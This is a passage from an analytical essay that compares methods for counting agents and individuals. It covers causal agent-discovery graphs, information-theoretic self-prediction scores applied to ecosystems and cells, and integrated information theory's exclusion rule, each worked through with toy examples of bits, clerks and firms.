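A coarser graph of the same program might include only A, S and R. The critic isn't in this graph, so an experimenter who holds everything else in the graph fixed no longer freezes the critic. Swapping the effects of the two actions now changes the actor's rule directly, and a terminal edge runs from the mechanism of R to the mechanism of A. This graph contains one agent, whose utility is the reward.

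Kenton and colleagues call the two-agent graph correct, and they call the one-agent graph, which leaves out the critic, an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. They reject a graph that includes both parts but treats only the critic as an agent. A modeller might draw that graph because the actor only follows the critic's advice, but this overlooks that the actor adapts. Standard analysis of the graph implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, which is plainly wrong.

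They gave no argument that the coarse graph is accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is, by showing that every change to the state or reward mechanism in the coarse graph has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the program then takes the same action in both, the one with the higher expected reward. The proof assumes that the critic predicts rewards exactly. If the critic overestimated the reward from action 2, the actor would sometimes choose the worse action, and describing the program as one agent that maximises reward would lead to false predictions.

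This lets nested agents coexist in a limited way. The actor and the critic are agents in one graph, the whole program is an agent in the other, and both graphs can be accurate. The approach does not extend as easily to systems that overlap without being nested. In the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, no detailed variable may belong to two coarse ones, so a coarse graph could not show the firm and the chess club as separate agents if both included the same decision by the clerk.

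The number of agents in the program therefore depends on which variables someone lists. In *Discovering Agents*, a forum post summarising the paper, Kenton (as zac_kenton, 2022) expected that using fewer variables would preserve the presence of agency but not the exact number of agents, and added that there were no results on this yet. It is doubtful that agency always survives such a change. A graph that kept only the mouse's choice would have no arrows, and so no agents, and the paper warns that coarse-graining may affect whether the method finds any agents. Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* describes the method more cautiously, as a way to discover "the presence of agents" given a set of variables and certain assumptions.

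### Two agents with one goal

Linking decisions through a shared utility gives the right answer when one agent acts more than once. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, an agent makes two decisions in a row, and a human may override either. Both decisions serve the same utility, so terminal edges link them and they get the same colour.

The assistance game has the same pattern of edges but two agents. A human knows their own preferences and makes two decisions. A robot, which can't observe those preferences directly, watches what the human does and makes two more decisions. All four decisions affect one utility that the human and robot share. Terminal edges run from that utility to all four decision rules, so Algorithm 2 identifies only one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error in the colouring rule and believe the mechanised graph is right.

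They suggest fixing the rule with a condition called sufficient recall, citing Milch and Koller's *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2008). An agent's decisions meet this condition if the arrows among their decision rules never form a loop.

A loop might reveal a second agent, as an office example shows. A clerk can see whether an invoice is wrong and puts it in one of two trays. Only the manager can stop the payment, but the manager sees only which tray the invoice is in. Both want to save the firm money. The clerk's best rule for using the trays depends on how the manager will read them, and the manager's best way of reading them depends on the clerk's rule, so the arrows form a loop. If one person did both jobs and remembered the invoice, they wouldn't need to interpret the tray, and the loop would disappear. A loop is therefore a sign that the two decisions don't draw on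 one memory.

Kenton and colleagues leave the details to future work. Small changes to the example suggest that the condition would count too few agents in some cases and too many in others. If the manager could see the invoice as well as the tray, the loop would disappear, and the clerk and manager would again count as one agent. A person who sorted the invoices in the morning and remembered only the trays by the afternoon would count as two agents.

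Jørgensen and colleagues also consider shared utility, but ask whether two decision-makers behave as a single agent would. In their example, each of two agents chooses 0 or 1. Both get 1 if they both choose 0, both get 2 if they both choose 1, and otherwise they get nothing. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there indefinitely. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair therefore don't count as one agent if each makes the best response to what the other is doing. They do if each assumes that the other will adapt, because both then choose 1.

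Algorithm 2 would merge the two colleagues in either case, because its colours depend on what the decisions serve, not on how the colleagues reason about each other. Jørgensen et al. have the better test of whether a pair acts as a unit, but their work doesn't provide the missing rule for the assistance game. They define an agent as a single decision rule that responds rationally to some utility, so the human's two decisions would start out as two agents, and the whole game would start with four.

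Merging is also transitive, another consequence that Kenton and colleagues do not draw. Suppose employees 1 and 2 share one bonus, and employees 2 and 3 share another. Terminal edges link each bonus to the decisions of both employees who share it, so the decisions of all three are connected through employee 2. All three employees therefore get the same colour and count as one agent, even though employees 1 and 3 have no bonus in common.

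If 100 employees are in a row and each shares a bonus with the next, the 99 bonuses link them into one agent. If the firm abolishes the middle bonus, there are two agents. The size of the bonuses makes no difference, because a terminal edge needs only one experiment in which the decision rule responds. An experimenter can fix employee 2's larger bonus so that nothing employee 2 does will change it, and then the smaller bonus alone will guide the decision. This seems a serious fault in a rule for counting agents, since most people in an economy are connected by some chain of small shared interests.

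The rule can even treat two opponents as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent who wants more bicycles in the world and another who wants fewer. They object to giving the two agents separate utility nodes, because the connection between the nodes would be logical rather than causal. But if the graph contains only the number of bicycles, both decision rules respond to its mechanism and both arrows are terminal, so Algorithm 2 would give the two agents the same colour. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by treating a utility as a function of the variables instead of a variable in the graph, so the opponents can care about the same number and still have different utilities.

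### When does the agent begin?

The boundary this test draws can also include the earlier process that created a device. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so on Kenton and colleagues' account it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the conversion. Together, the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt, so the larger system passes the test.

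Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The learned policy is frozen after training, so it generally will not change if its actions start having different effects. Training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. They admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

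Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, applies the same reasoning to living things in the comments on zac_kenton's post. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he concludes that it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He contrasts these cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. He counts humans as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but thinks an ant defending its queen probably doesn't qualify. Everitt calls his thoughts on this half-developed, and the paper's definition makes no such distinction.

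Including the maker doesn't always raise the number of agents. One of the paper's examples has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because its makers would have produced a different one if temperature had a different scale. If the graph leaves out only the reading, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each graph has one agent, but which variables are its decision and its utility depends on what the graph includes.

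All of this assumes that we can distinguish a policy from the behaviour it produces. Ryan Carey, another commenter on the post, objects that the paper provides no formal way to do this for a physical system, and doubts that an objectively right answer exists. Everitt agrees that the method needs this distinction, but replies that repetition can provide it. If a program plays a row of slot machines repeatedly, its choice and its winnings within one round are ordinary variables, and the rule it carries into the next round is a mechanism.

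The reply works for the mouse and the slot machines, where it is obvious what a round is. It helps less with a firm's decision to merge with a rival, which may happen only once. Where the length of a round is open to choice, the length chosen can determine the number of agents. If a round is one winter, the thermostat's rule stays the same from round to round, so there is no agent. But the manufacturer revises the rule between generations of products, so there is one agent if a round is one generation.

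## What happens when every grouping of parts is scored for self-prediction?

The experiments with the mouse work only if someone can change the ice and the cheese. A visitor who can only watch the clerk's office, and doesn't know which of its contents are people, would need a test that works from a record of events alone. The visitor could take every possible group of parts and measure how well each group's present state predicts its next one.

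Krakauer and colleagues build their theory of biological individuality on this idea. They distrust the usual signs of an individual, such as a membrane or the ability to reproduce, because plausible individuals can lack them. In many ant species, most workers never reproduce, and neither does the colony as a whole, yet the colony's past and future are clearly connected. They define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and they treat a collection as more of an individual when it carries more information.

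The boundary is therefore an output of this test. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n parts into a system and an environment (both sides must contain something), and the test can score each one. But someone still has to choose which parts to record and how much time to leave between recorded states.

### Two scores

The entropy of a variable, H, measures how uncertain we are about its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another:

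I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

For two coins tossed separately, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If someone always turns the second coin to match the first, the pair has only two possible states, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

Let S be the present state of a system, S′ its next state, and E the present state of its environment. Krakauer and colleagues define

organismal score = I(S′; S)

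colonial score = I(S′; S | E)

The organismal score is the self-prediction score, the number of bits of information that the system's present state gives about its next state. The colonial score is the number of bits that the system's present state gives about its next state to someone who already knows the state of the environment.

An example world has two parts, X and Y, each a bit that starts as 0 or 1 at random, independently of the other. Under one wiring, each bit keeps its value from step to step, and under another, the bits swap values at every step.

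When each bit keeps its value, X's current value determines its next value, so X scores 1 bit, and so does Y. The pair has four equally likely states, and each leads to a different next state, so the pair scores 2 bits. When the bits swap values, X's next value is Y's current value, which can't be predicted from X. Each bit alone then scores 0, but the pair still scores 2 bits.

| Wiring | X alone | Y alone | Pair | Pair, per part |
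|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Swap | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With a pass mark of 1 bit, the keep-all rule finds three individuals in the first world, two of them nested in the third, and only one in the second. The count also depends on how often the visitor records the bits. If the visitor recorded them only at every second step, each swapping bit would have returned to its old value, and the count in the second world would rise from one to three. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is critical.

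In both of these worlds the colonial scores equal the self-prediction scores, but the two can differ. In a town where the wind blows all day from the east or all day from the west, at random, a weathervane has a self-prediction score of 1 bit, because it will point in a minute where it points now. Its colonial score is 0, because anyone who knows the wind learns nothing more from looking at the vane. A lamp with a push button that has an even chance of being pressed at each step has a self-prediction score of 0, because whether it is on now doesn't help us predict whether it will be on next. Its colonial score is 1, because its present state determines its next one if we also know whether somebody is pressing the button.

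The self-prediction score counts any prediction we could make from either the system or its environment alone as the system's. The colonial score attributes those predictions to the environment, but also includes whatever we can predict only by knowing both.

### Why the largest group always wins

Suppose we add a part D to the system S. The rules for mutual information let us split the score of the enlarged system into three terms:

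I(S′, D′; S, D) = I(S′; S) + I(D′; S | S′) + I(S′, D′; D | S)

The first term on the right is the old score. The second is the information S provides about the future of the new part, and the third is the information the new part provides about the future of the enlarged system, in each case beyond what we already knew. Neither of the last two terms can be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so adding a part can't lower the score. When Y joins X, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 if the bits hold and 0 + 1 + 1 if they swap.

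The colonial score also never falls when a group gains parts, so no group can outscore the whole world. The keep-best rule, applied to raw scores, would therefore select the entire office, including the pigeon on the windowsill. Krakauer and colleagues derive this result and conclude that precise boundaries require some penalty for size, but they don't propose one.

They suggest enlarging a system step by step, and leaving a part in the environment if adding it doesn't raise the score. This would exclude a coin tossed at every step, but not a second bit Y that holds its value, since adding Y to X raises the score from 1 to 2 even though the two bits are unrelated.

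The simplest penalty for size is to divide the score by the number of parts. If two groups are unrelated, joining them gives a score per part that is an average of their separate scores per part, so the joined group can never beat the better of the two. A bit that keeps its value scores 1 alone, but only 0.5 per part when grouped with a coin toss. Division also picks out the pair when two bits swap values. When each bit keeps its own value, however, the pair and the two single bits all tie at 1.

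*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) counts a group as an individual if its self-prediction is a local peak, meaning that the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. With raw scores, nothing smaller than the whole could qualify, because no addition makes a raw score worse. With scores per part, only the pair qualifies in the world where the bits swap, which seems right. But nothing qualifies in the world where the bits hold, because adding one bit to the other leaves the score per part unchanged. If ties count, both single bits and the pair qualify. To get the natural answer of two individuals, we'd need an extra clause that prefers the smaller group in a tie. Another option is to subtract the parts' scores from the whole's, which is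 the idea behind integrated information. This gives 0 for the holding pair and 2 for the swapping pair.

Division has another drawback, which is that the score depends on how someone keeps the records. If a researcher records the same bit twice, the two entries together still score 1, or 0.5 per part. (Two copies started in the same state would lose out in the same way.)

Bourrat objects that Krakauer and colleagues consider only how accurate a prediction is, not how much computation it takes. With 100 calculations, one for each thing at each step, an observer can follow ten cells for ten steps, or two groups of five cells for fifty. On Bourrat's account, a group is an individual if treating it as one thing saves calculations without much loss of accuracy. If three cells swim at 200, 220 and 240 degrees, their average heading of 220 degrees is within 20 degrees of each. If they swim at 80,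 240 and 350 degrees, the average is wrong by as much as 143 degrees, and it is better to follow them separately. This is a sensible way to take size into account, but the acceptable error depends on what the observer wants to know, so two observers could count different numbers of individuals and both be right.

### Groups of species

Rajpal and colleagues applied the score per part to simulated ecosystems. In their model a species is a string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 possible species. Any two species have a one-in-four chance of being able to affect each other, for better or worse. An organism is more likely to reproduce if the species around it help its own, and less likely if the total population is large. Each bit in the offspring's string flips with a probability called the mutation rate, and a single flip makes the offspring a different species.

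An ecosystem of this kind tends to settle on a small set of species whose numbers stay stable for many generations. Then a disruptive mutant appears, the old species die out, and the populations fluctuate until another stable set forms. As the mutation rate rises, these unstable periods take up more of the time, and once the rate reaches about 0.05, stable sets stop forming.

For each mutation rate, Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations each. An ecosystem's statistics change as it evolves, so they compared the same generation across all runs instead of averaging over time within one run. For groups of 1 to 15 species, they then estimated how much information the group's populations gave about the same populations one generation later, and divided that by the number of species.

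| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score per species |
|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.03 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 |
| 0.05 and above | no stable populations |

At the low rates, groups of three to nine species all scored higher per species than single species did. Near the upper limit, where the ecosystem spent about half its time churning, groups no longer lasted long enough to predict much, and single species scored best.

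A high score might only mean that the members of a group respond to the same surroundings. Bourrat describes cells that swim towards the nearest patch of food. Cells near the same patch move together, and look like parts of one larger individual, even if they ignore one another. Bourrat suggests either checking whether they still move together in response to something else, such as light, or accounting for the environment in the score. Rajpal and colleagues report that the larger groups also stand out on scores that account for the environment. When they ran a version of the model in which all species affected one another equally, they found no organisation beyond pairs, which is good evidence that the particular pattern of help and harm between species produces the larger groups.

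A best size of six doesn't tell us how many individuals there are. It means that the average group of six that Rajpal and colleagues sampled carries more information about its future, per species, than the average sampled group of any other size. There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ possible groups of six among 1,024 species, and they sampled at most 100,000 groups of each size, starting with the most populous species. Many of those groups overlap. If an ecosystem consisted of two separate teams of six species, there would be 924 ways to pick six of the twelve, and only two of those would be the teams. Counting the teams would require identifying the groups at which the score peaks and deciding what to do when two of them share a species. Rajpal and colleagues set out to find the level at which selection operates, which doesn't require a count. Their smallest unit is also a whole species, so no individual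 organism could have appeared in the results.

### Eight cells in a chamber

Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, applied the two scores to *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled organism that swims and reproduces by splitting in two. They placed one cell in a round chamber 0.8 millimetres across and filmed it and its descendants at ten frames a second until there were eight cells. They tracked 105 cells across seven such families. They computed each cell's kinetic energy from its speed and treated the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber as that cell's environment.

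Subtracting a cell's colonial score from its self-prediction score gives a difference that is positive if the cell's own state and its siblings' states carry overlapping information about what the cell will do next. A cell counted as "coupled" if it shared information with its siblings and this difference was larger than chance would explain. If it shared information but the difference was within the range of chance, it counted as "information-closed". A cell that shared no detectable information with its siblings was "independent".

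| Stage of the cell's life | Coupled | Information-closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| Last | 75% | 13% | 10% |

(A few cells fitted none of the three classes.)

Ikegami and colleagues conclude that the community comes first and individuality emerges from it. In their view, an information-closed cell has become autonomous while remaining part of the group. They found that these cells moved less like their parents than coupled cells did. The average difference between a daughter's kinetic energy distribution and its parent's was 0.276 for information-closed cells and 0.173 for coupled ones, on a measure where 0 means the distributions are identical.

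The evidence for this is thin. The contrast between those two classes was significant (p = 0.041 after correction), but the comparison of all three classes narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). Cells also slow down around each division, and the divisions are synchronised, so siblings would tend to slow down and speed up together at the beginning and end of their lives even if they didn't influence each other. For a similar reason, Ikegami and colleagues left out those stages when they compared daughters with parents, but the same problem makes the 97% hard to interpret. They acknowledge that they studied one species, seven communities and one measure of behaviour.

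In the middle stage, a cell's own state carried an average of 0.940 bits about its next state, while the average state of its siblings carried 0.050 bits. The cell's own state was the better predictor for all 98 cells examined at that stage. This is unsurprising when each time step lasts a fraction of a second, and it fits an ordinary picture of separate cells at least as well as one in which the community comes first.

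Ikegami and colleagues scored only single cells, so their study also can't show whether the community is itself an individual. If eight cells averaging 0.94 bits each were entirely unrelated, the group would score about 7.5 bits. A group score well above 7.5 bits would be evidence for a composite individual.

### Patterns that change places

The scores so far belong to a fixed set of parts. Biehl instead identifies entities as patterns in which every part makes the rest more probable. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) defines a pattern as a particular set of values at chosen places and times, such as "X is 0 at step 1 and Y is 0 at step 2". An entity can therefore occupy different parts of the system at different times, as a glider does in the game of life.

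Biehl measures how strongly a pattern holds together by dividing its probability by the product of its parts' probabilities and taking the base-2 logarithm. The pattern's value is the lowest result across all ways of splitting it into parts, and an entity has a positive value.

One of his examples is the world in which two bits, X and Y, hold their values for three steps. "X is 0 at steps 1 and 2" has a probability of 1/2, and so does each half of it, so the calculation gives log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. "X is 0 and Y is 0 at step 1" has a probability of 1/4, which equals the product of its halves, so it gives 0. No entity in this world includes both bits, so this method separates X from Y, which a raw self-prediction score does not do.

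However, every possible history of this world contains eight entities instead of two, with four for each bit. For X, they are the patterns that cover steps 1 and 2, steps 2 and 3, steps 1 and 3, and all three steps. The first is nested in the last, and the first and second overlap at step 2. The third skips a step, as though X had stopped existing and then come back, which Biehl admits is counterintuitive. All eight score exactly 1 bit, so keeping only the highest-scoring entities wouldn't reduce the number.

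Biehl didn't try the swap wiring, but the calculation is the same. A value that starts in X is in Y at step 2 and back in X at step 3, and the pattern that follows it scores 1 bit. Again there are eight entities, four for each of the two travelling values, and none contains both values. Self-prediction scores, which are calculated for the fixed positions X and Y, suggest that this world is one inseparable pair. Biehl's method follows the values as they move, so it finds two separate things that keep changing places.

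Biehl also worked out an example with noise. Both bits keep their values with a probability of 0.97, and each of the other three combinations follows with a probability of 0.01. In a history without any flips, the original eight entities remain and are more than ten times as integrated as the rest, but some weakly integrated entities now include both bits. These appear because the two bits are no longer quite independent. When one flips, the other also flips half the time.

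This method is practical only for tiny worlds and could not be run on an office. The six variables in the first example can already be divided up in 203 ways, and that number grows faster than exponentially as variables are added. A Game of Life on a seven-by-seven grid has 147 variables over three steps, and about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴ conceivable histories.

### Persistence without a goal

A bit that holds its value gets the highest score a single bit can get, even though it doesn't pursue anything. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, give the example of a snowflake, which organises itself into an intricate structure but melts when the air warms. They would consider it adaptive if it could move away from the heat. They are writing about life, but the objection is at least as strong for agency. Rajpal and colleagues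 say that groups of species can have more "information-theoretic agency" than single species, yet predators and prey can keep each other's numbers steady without the group doing anything we'd call acting.

Agents can also score badly. Suppose half of all invoices are wrong, at random, and the clerk pays every correct invoice and no others. If the visitor records only the decisions, each decision gives no information about the next, so the clerk scores 0. The colonial score is also 0, because the invoice alone determines the decision. A clerk who ignored the invoices and always repeated the previous decision would score 1 bit.

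Having the visitor also record what the clerk knows, including the rule for handling invoices, would not necessarily raise the score. The rule persists, but if it never varies in the record, its entropy is 0 and it adds nothing. Yang and colleagues complain more generally that mutual information depends on which states happened to occur. They prefer to calculate what would happen if every state of the system and its environment were equally likely. This requires knowing the mechanism, or learning it from data, rather than just watching.

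They also propose a different measure, flexibility, which is the information that system and environment together give about the system's next state, minus what each gives separately. A bit that holds its value has a flexibility of 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the measure excludes mere persistence. The push-button lamp scores 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible score for something with two states. The careful clerk's decisions score 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. Flexibility may be a useful sign of how closely a system's response depends on both its own state and its surroundings, but it doesn't identify goals.

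Krakauer and colleagues can fairly answer that they set out to define individuals, not agents. But they also say that an individual needs some robustness, typically a mechanism that monitors its internal states and corrects deviations, and that this helps to distinguish biological systems from merely physical ones. Their formulas don't test for this robustness. A room with a thermostat-controlled heater and a well-insulated cellar could leave the same record of steady temperatures, and would then get the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to let in cold air and see what happened, which is the kind of experiment causal discovery requires.

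Biehl can answer that entities are only candidates for agency, and that a second step deals with goals. This division is reasonable, but the first step must not discard any agents. A visitor who recorded only the clerks' decisions would discard the careful clerk at that step and keep the lazy one.

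## What happens when overlapping systems may not both count?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. Its supporters start from properties they find self-evident in every experience and infer what a physical system would need in order to have them. Critics dispute this starting point, which *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism* calls "purportedly self-evident". According to *Consciousness*, they also object that the theory isn't functionalist, because it judges a system by its wiring rather than by what the wiring does.

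Under integrated information theory, if two systems overlap, at most one of them counts. The theory's mathematics can be useful for counting even if one doesn't accept the theory. Integrated information can fall when a group gains a part, but self-prediction scores never do, so they need a separate penalty for size.

Some of the theory's proponents have also used it to define agency. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, give a two-part definition, which they credit to earlier work by Larissa Albantakis, one of the paper's authors. An agent is an open physical system that

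1. has stable causal borders, which the system itself defines and maintains, and
2. can perform actions whose causes originate within it.

Juel and colleagues' experiments concern the second condition. They evolved simulated creatures ("animats") that move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each has up to eight on-off units: sensors, motors and hidden units in between. For every move, they worked out which units caused it, what caused those units to be in that state, and so on, going back up to 15 steps. In creatures that evolved with one sensor instead of two, hidden units accounted for a larger share of the causes, because these creatures had to rely more on memory.

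But the share depends on which units belong to the creature, and the experimenters decided that in advance. A manager's instruction is an outside cause of what the clerk does if the clerk is the agent, but an inside cause if the firm is. So the second condition can't be applied until the first has set the agent's boundary.

### Cutting a system at its weakest point

The theory looks for borders by calculating how much a system would lose if someone cut it in two. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives the current form of the calculation, which needs a list of units and a table of what follows every possible state. To fill in the table, an experimenter has to set the units to each state in turn, so watching the system run isn't enough. Units outside the candidate system stay fixed in their current state.

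The calculation then has three steps.

1. Find the next state that the system's present state does most to bring about, compared with chance.
2. Divide the system into parts and replace the signals between them with coin tosses. Do this for every possible division, and for signals in either direction or both.
3. Measure how much less probable the next state becomes:

loss = p(intact) × log₂ [ p(intact) / p(cut) ]

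The same steps apply to the past, using the previous state that best accounts for the present one, and the smaller of the two losses counts. The weakest point is the cut that causes the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could have severed. The loss from that cut is the system's integrated information. If some part only sends signals to the rest, or only receives them, a cut in the unused direction causes no loss, so the integrated information is 0.

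In the swap wiring, each bit takes the other's value. Cutting both signals makes each bit's next value random, so the probability of the pair's next state falls from 1 to 1/4, a loss of log₂ 4 = 2. Cutting only one signal loses 1. The loss per connection is the same for both cuts, and the theory breaks such ties by taking the larger loss, so the pair scores 2. In the hold wiring, no signal passes between the bits, so cutting them apart loses nothing. But each bit depends on its own previous value, and replacing that value with a coin toss loses 1.

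| Wiring | X alone | Y alone | Pair | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 0 | X and Y separately |
| Swap | 0 | 0 | 2 | the pair |

Most people would want this answer, which counts two things in the first world and one in the second. The raw self-prediction score gave the pair 2 bits in both worlds.

A system whose signals travel in only one direction scores 0, however intelligent its behaviour. The go-playing network that passed the agents-and-devices test sends signals only from its input layer towards its output layer, so it would have no causal border.

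### The highest scorer excludes the rest

To find the systems that count, known in the theory as complexes, one scores every group of units, keeps the highest scorer, discards every group that overlaps it, and repeats with the remaining groups. This is the repeating version of the keep-best rule.

*System Integrated Information* works through an example with eight units, which form 255 possible groups. Unit F, which mostly repeats its own last value, has the highest score, 0.49. This rules out every other group containing F. Of the remaining groups, the one made up of A, B, C, D and E scores highest, at 0.12, and its strongest connections form a loop. G and H then form a group that scores 0.06. These three groups are the complexes. Smaller groups within the five score poorly because a cut can separate one member without breaking a strong connection. Adding G to the five also lowers the score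 because it creates a new weak point.

F ranks first, which is a little worrying, because a unit that does almost nothing except persist scores four times as high as five units that constantly affect one another. So a high score here, as with self-prediction, is not a sign of a goal.

Ties between systems that don't overlap are harmless, as with the two holding bits. When overlapping systems tie for the highest score, *System Integrated Information* drops both, on the ground that neither is definite, and the search continues among the remaining groups. In an invented example, a clerk works with two managers, and each clerk-manager pair scores 0.5. The clerk alone scores 0.3, each manager alone 0.2, and all other groups 0.1. Both pairs drop out, the clerk wins the next round, and then each manager counts too, making three complexes. If one pair scored 0.501 instead, it would win outright and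 leave only the other manager, making two complexes. A difference of 0.001 can therefore change the count, though exact ties are probably rare outside toy examples.

### Borders without exclusion

Most of the work on agency and autonomy does not use this rule. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017), Marshall, Kim and colleagues looked for causal borders at every local peak, meaning a group whose score falls if it gains or loses a unit. They used the version of the theory that Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi published in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014).

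Their subject was a model of cell division in fission yeast, with nine proteins that are each present or absent. One of them, SK, sends signals to the others and receives none, so it falls outside every border. Among the other eight, in the state where the cycle ends, five groups scored above 0 and three were local peaks:

| Group | Integrated information |
|---|---|
| All eight proteins | 0.431 |
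| Six of the eight | 0.001 |
| Three of those six | 0.090 |

The three groups are nested. The exclusion rule would keep only the group of eight, while a rule that keeps every local peak would keep all three as systems with borders. Marshall and colleagues don't call any of them an agent, and nothing in the model resembles a deliberate action. But if a network like this also met the second condition for agency, someone would have to decide whether it contained one agent or three.

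Stability might help to decide which system counts. The group of eight was a local peak in all eight division-cycle states for which the score could be calculated. Marshall and colleagues also tested a stripped-down network with only the connections needed to pass through the same sequence of states. As a whole it scored 0, and its largest integrated group, of six proteins, was a local peak in only three of the eight states. Only the original network has a stable border, but a test based on this sequence alone could not tell the two networks apart.

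Borders found this way can be surprising. Marshall and colleagues point out that a full model of a yeast cell might place the cell's membrane outside the border, as a favourable condition for the system rather than a part of it. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) found that the border of one of the block-catching creatures enclosed only its three hidden units. Inside the creature, the sensors only send signals and the motors only receive them, so both technically belong to the environment. This may seem odd to anyone who thinks of an agent as something that perceives and acts, since the border leaves out the parts that do so.

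Albantakis and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the theory differently here than it is used for consciousness. To be conscious, a system must score higher than every overlapping system, at every level of detail. To study autonomy, they look at borders that separate an agent's internal mechanisms from its surroundings. So the ban on overlapping systems comes from the theory of consciousness, not from the two-part definition of agency.

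### Which level of detail?

A brain can be described atom by atom, neuron by neuron, or as a few dozen regions, and either millisecond by millisecond or minute by minute. The theory calls this choice the grain, and applies the exclusion rule to it too. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) holds that the right grain is the one at which the system's integrated information is highest.

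The most detailed description of a system does not always score highest, even though it leaves nothing out. For the block-catching creature, Albantakis and colleagues built each hidden unit and motor out of between 10 and 17 simple logic gates, which take four steps to do what the larger unit does in one. The 43 gates inside the three hidden units score 0.032, because at one point a cut affects only the two gates on either side of it. The score is higher when the gates are described as three units, because the effects of the same cut have time to spread and do more damage.

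The coarser, three-unit description also gives a cause for the combination of motor states that moves the creature left, with the first motor on and the second off. The gate-level description gives one cause for the first motor being on and another for the second being off, but none for the two occurring together.

The level of detail in a description can change the agent count. An actor-critic program could be two agents in a detailed causal graph and one in a coarse graph, and both graphs could be accurate. Under the exclusion rule, only one description can be right, because two descriptions of the same system are overlapping candidates.

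### Neurons, brain and firm

If the clerk's brain is a complex, then neither the firm that contains it nor any single neuron in it is a complex. If the firm is a complex, none of its employees' brains is. The rule also applies to systems that overlap without one containing the other, so the firm and the chess club cannot both be complexes if the clerk's brain is part of each.

Neurons may still count as units of a complex, a lesser status than being complexes themselves. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a neuron can be a unit if it scores higher than anything inside it, even if it scores lower than the brain. The same rule would let a firm have people as its units, but those people would then not be complexes themselves.

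A firm seems unlikely to score higher than its members' brains. In one example in *System Integrated Information*, the integrated information of four units with no particular weak point in their connections is 48% of their total power over their own states. When four units form two close pairs with weak links between them, the figure is 21%. A firm looks much more like the two pairs, since its members exchange a few thousand words a day while the neurons in each head signal constantly. But nobody has calculated the score of a brain or a firm at any grain, and a firm might score higher when described month by month.

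The philosopher Christian List accepts that firms can be agents, and has used the theory to argue tentatively that they are not conscious. If he is right about both, an agent need not be a complex. A firm might still have a border in the weaker sense of a local peak, depending on whether adding, say, a regular supplier would raise or lower its score.

### Losing status to a larger system

Another philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, has objected to what the rule implies for the members of a group. In the toy example of the three-part office, a higher score for the firm was enough to stop its members from counting. The same would be true of real employees. If a better messaging system raised their firm's score from just below that of their brains to just above it, they would all immediately stop being complexes, and they would become complexes again whenever the system broke down.

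The jump occurs even in a world of two bits. Suppose that each bit, at every step, either keeps its own value or copies the other's, and that both bits are currently on. (The example is new, but the scores follow the definitions in *System Integrated Information*.)

| Chance that a bit keeps its own value | Each bit alone | Pair | Number of complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.398 | 0.403 | 1 |
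| 64% | 0.409 | 0.392 | 2 |

The scores change by about 3%, but the count doubles. (The theory's 2023 revision treats a system's surroundings slightly differently, which moves the switch to between 61% and 62%.) Any threshold rule produces sharp changes somewhere, and a pass mark of 0.4 would also exclude each bit in the first row. The exclusion rule is peculiar because under it a system can lose its status through a change entirely outside it.

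*How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, for the theory's supporters, systems that lose the contest do not "truly exist" and exist at best from the perspective of some other conscious entity. If the same were true of agents, the clerk would be only a convenient way for the firm to describe part of itself.

The defence rests on the claim that every experience is definite. Someone who wakes in a bedroom experiences the whole scene in front of them, not just its left half, and doesn't experience the wall behind their head. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a definite set of units. They choose this set by the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". They argue that if one system exists as a whole because it has the highest score, then overlapping systems with lower scores do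 not, for the same reason.

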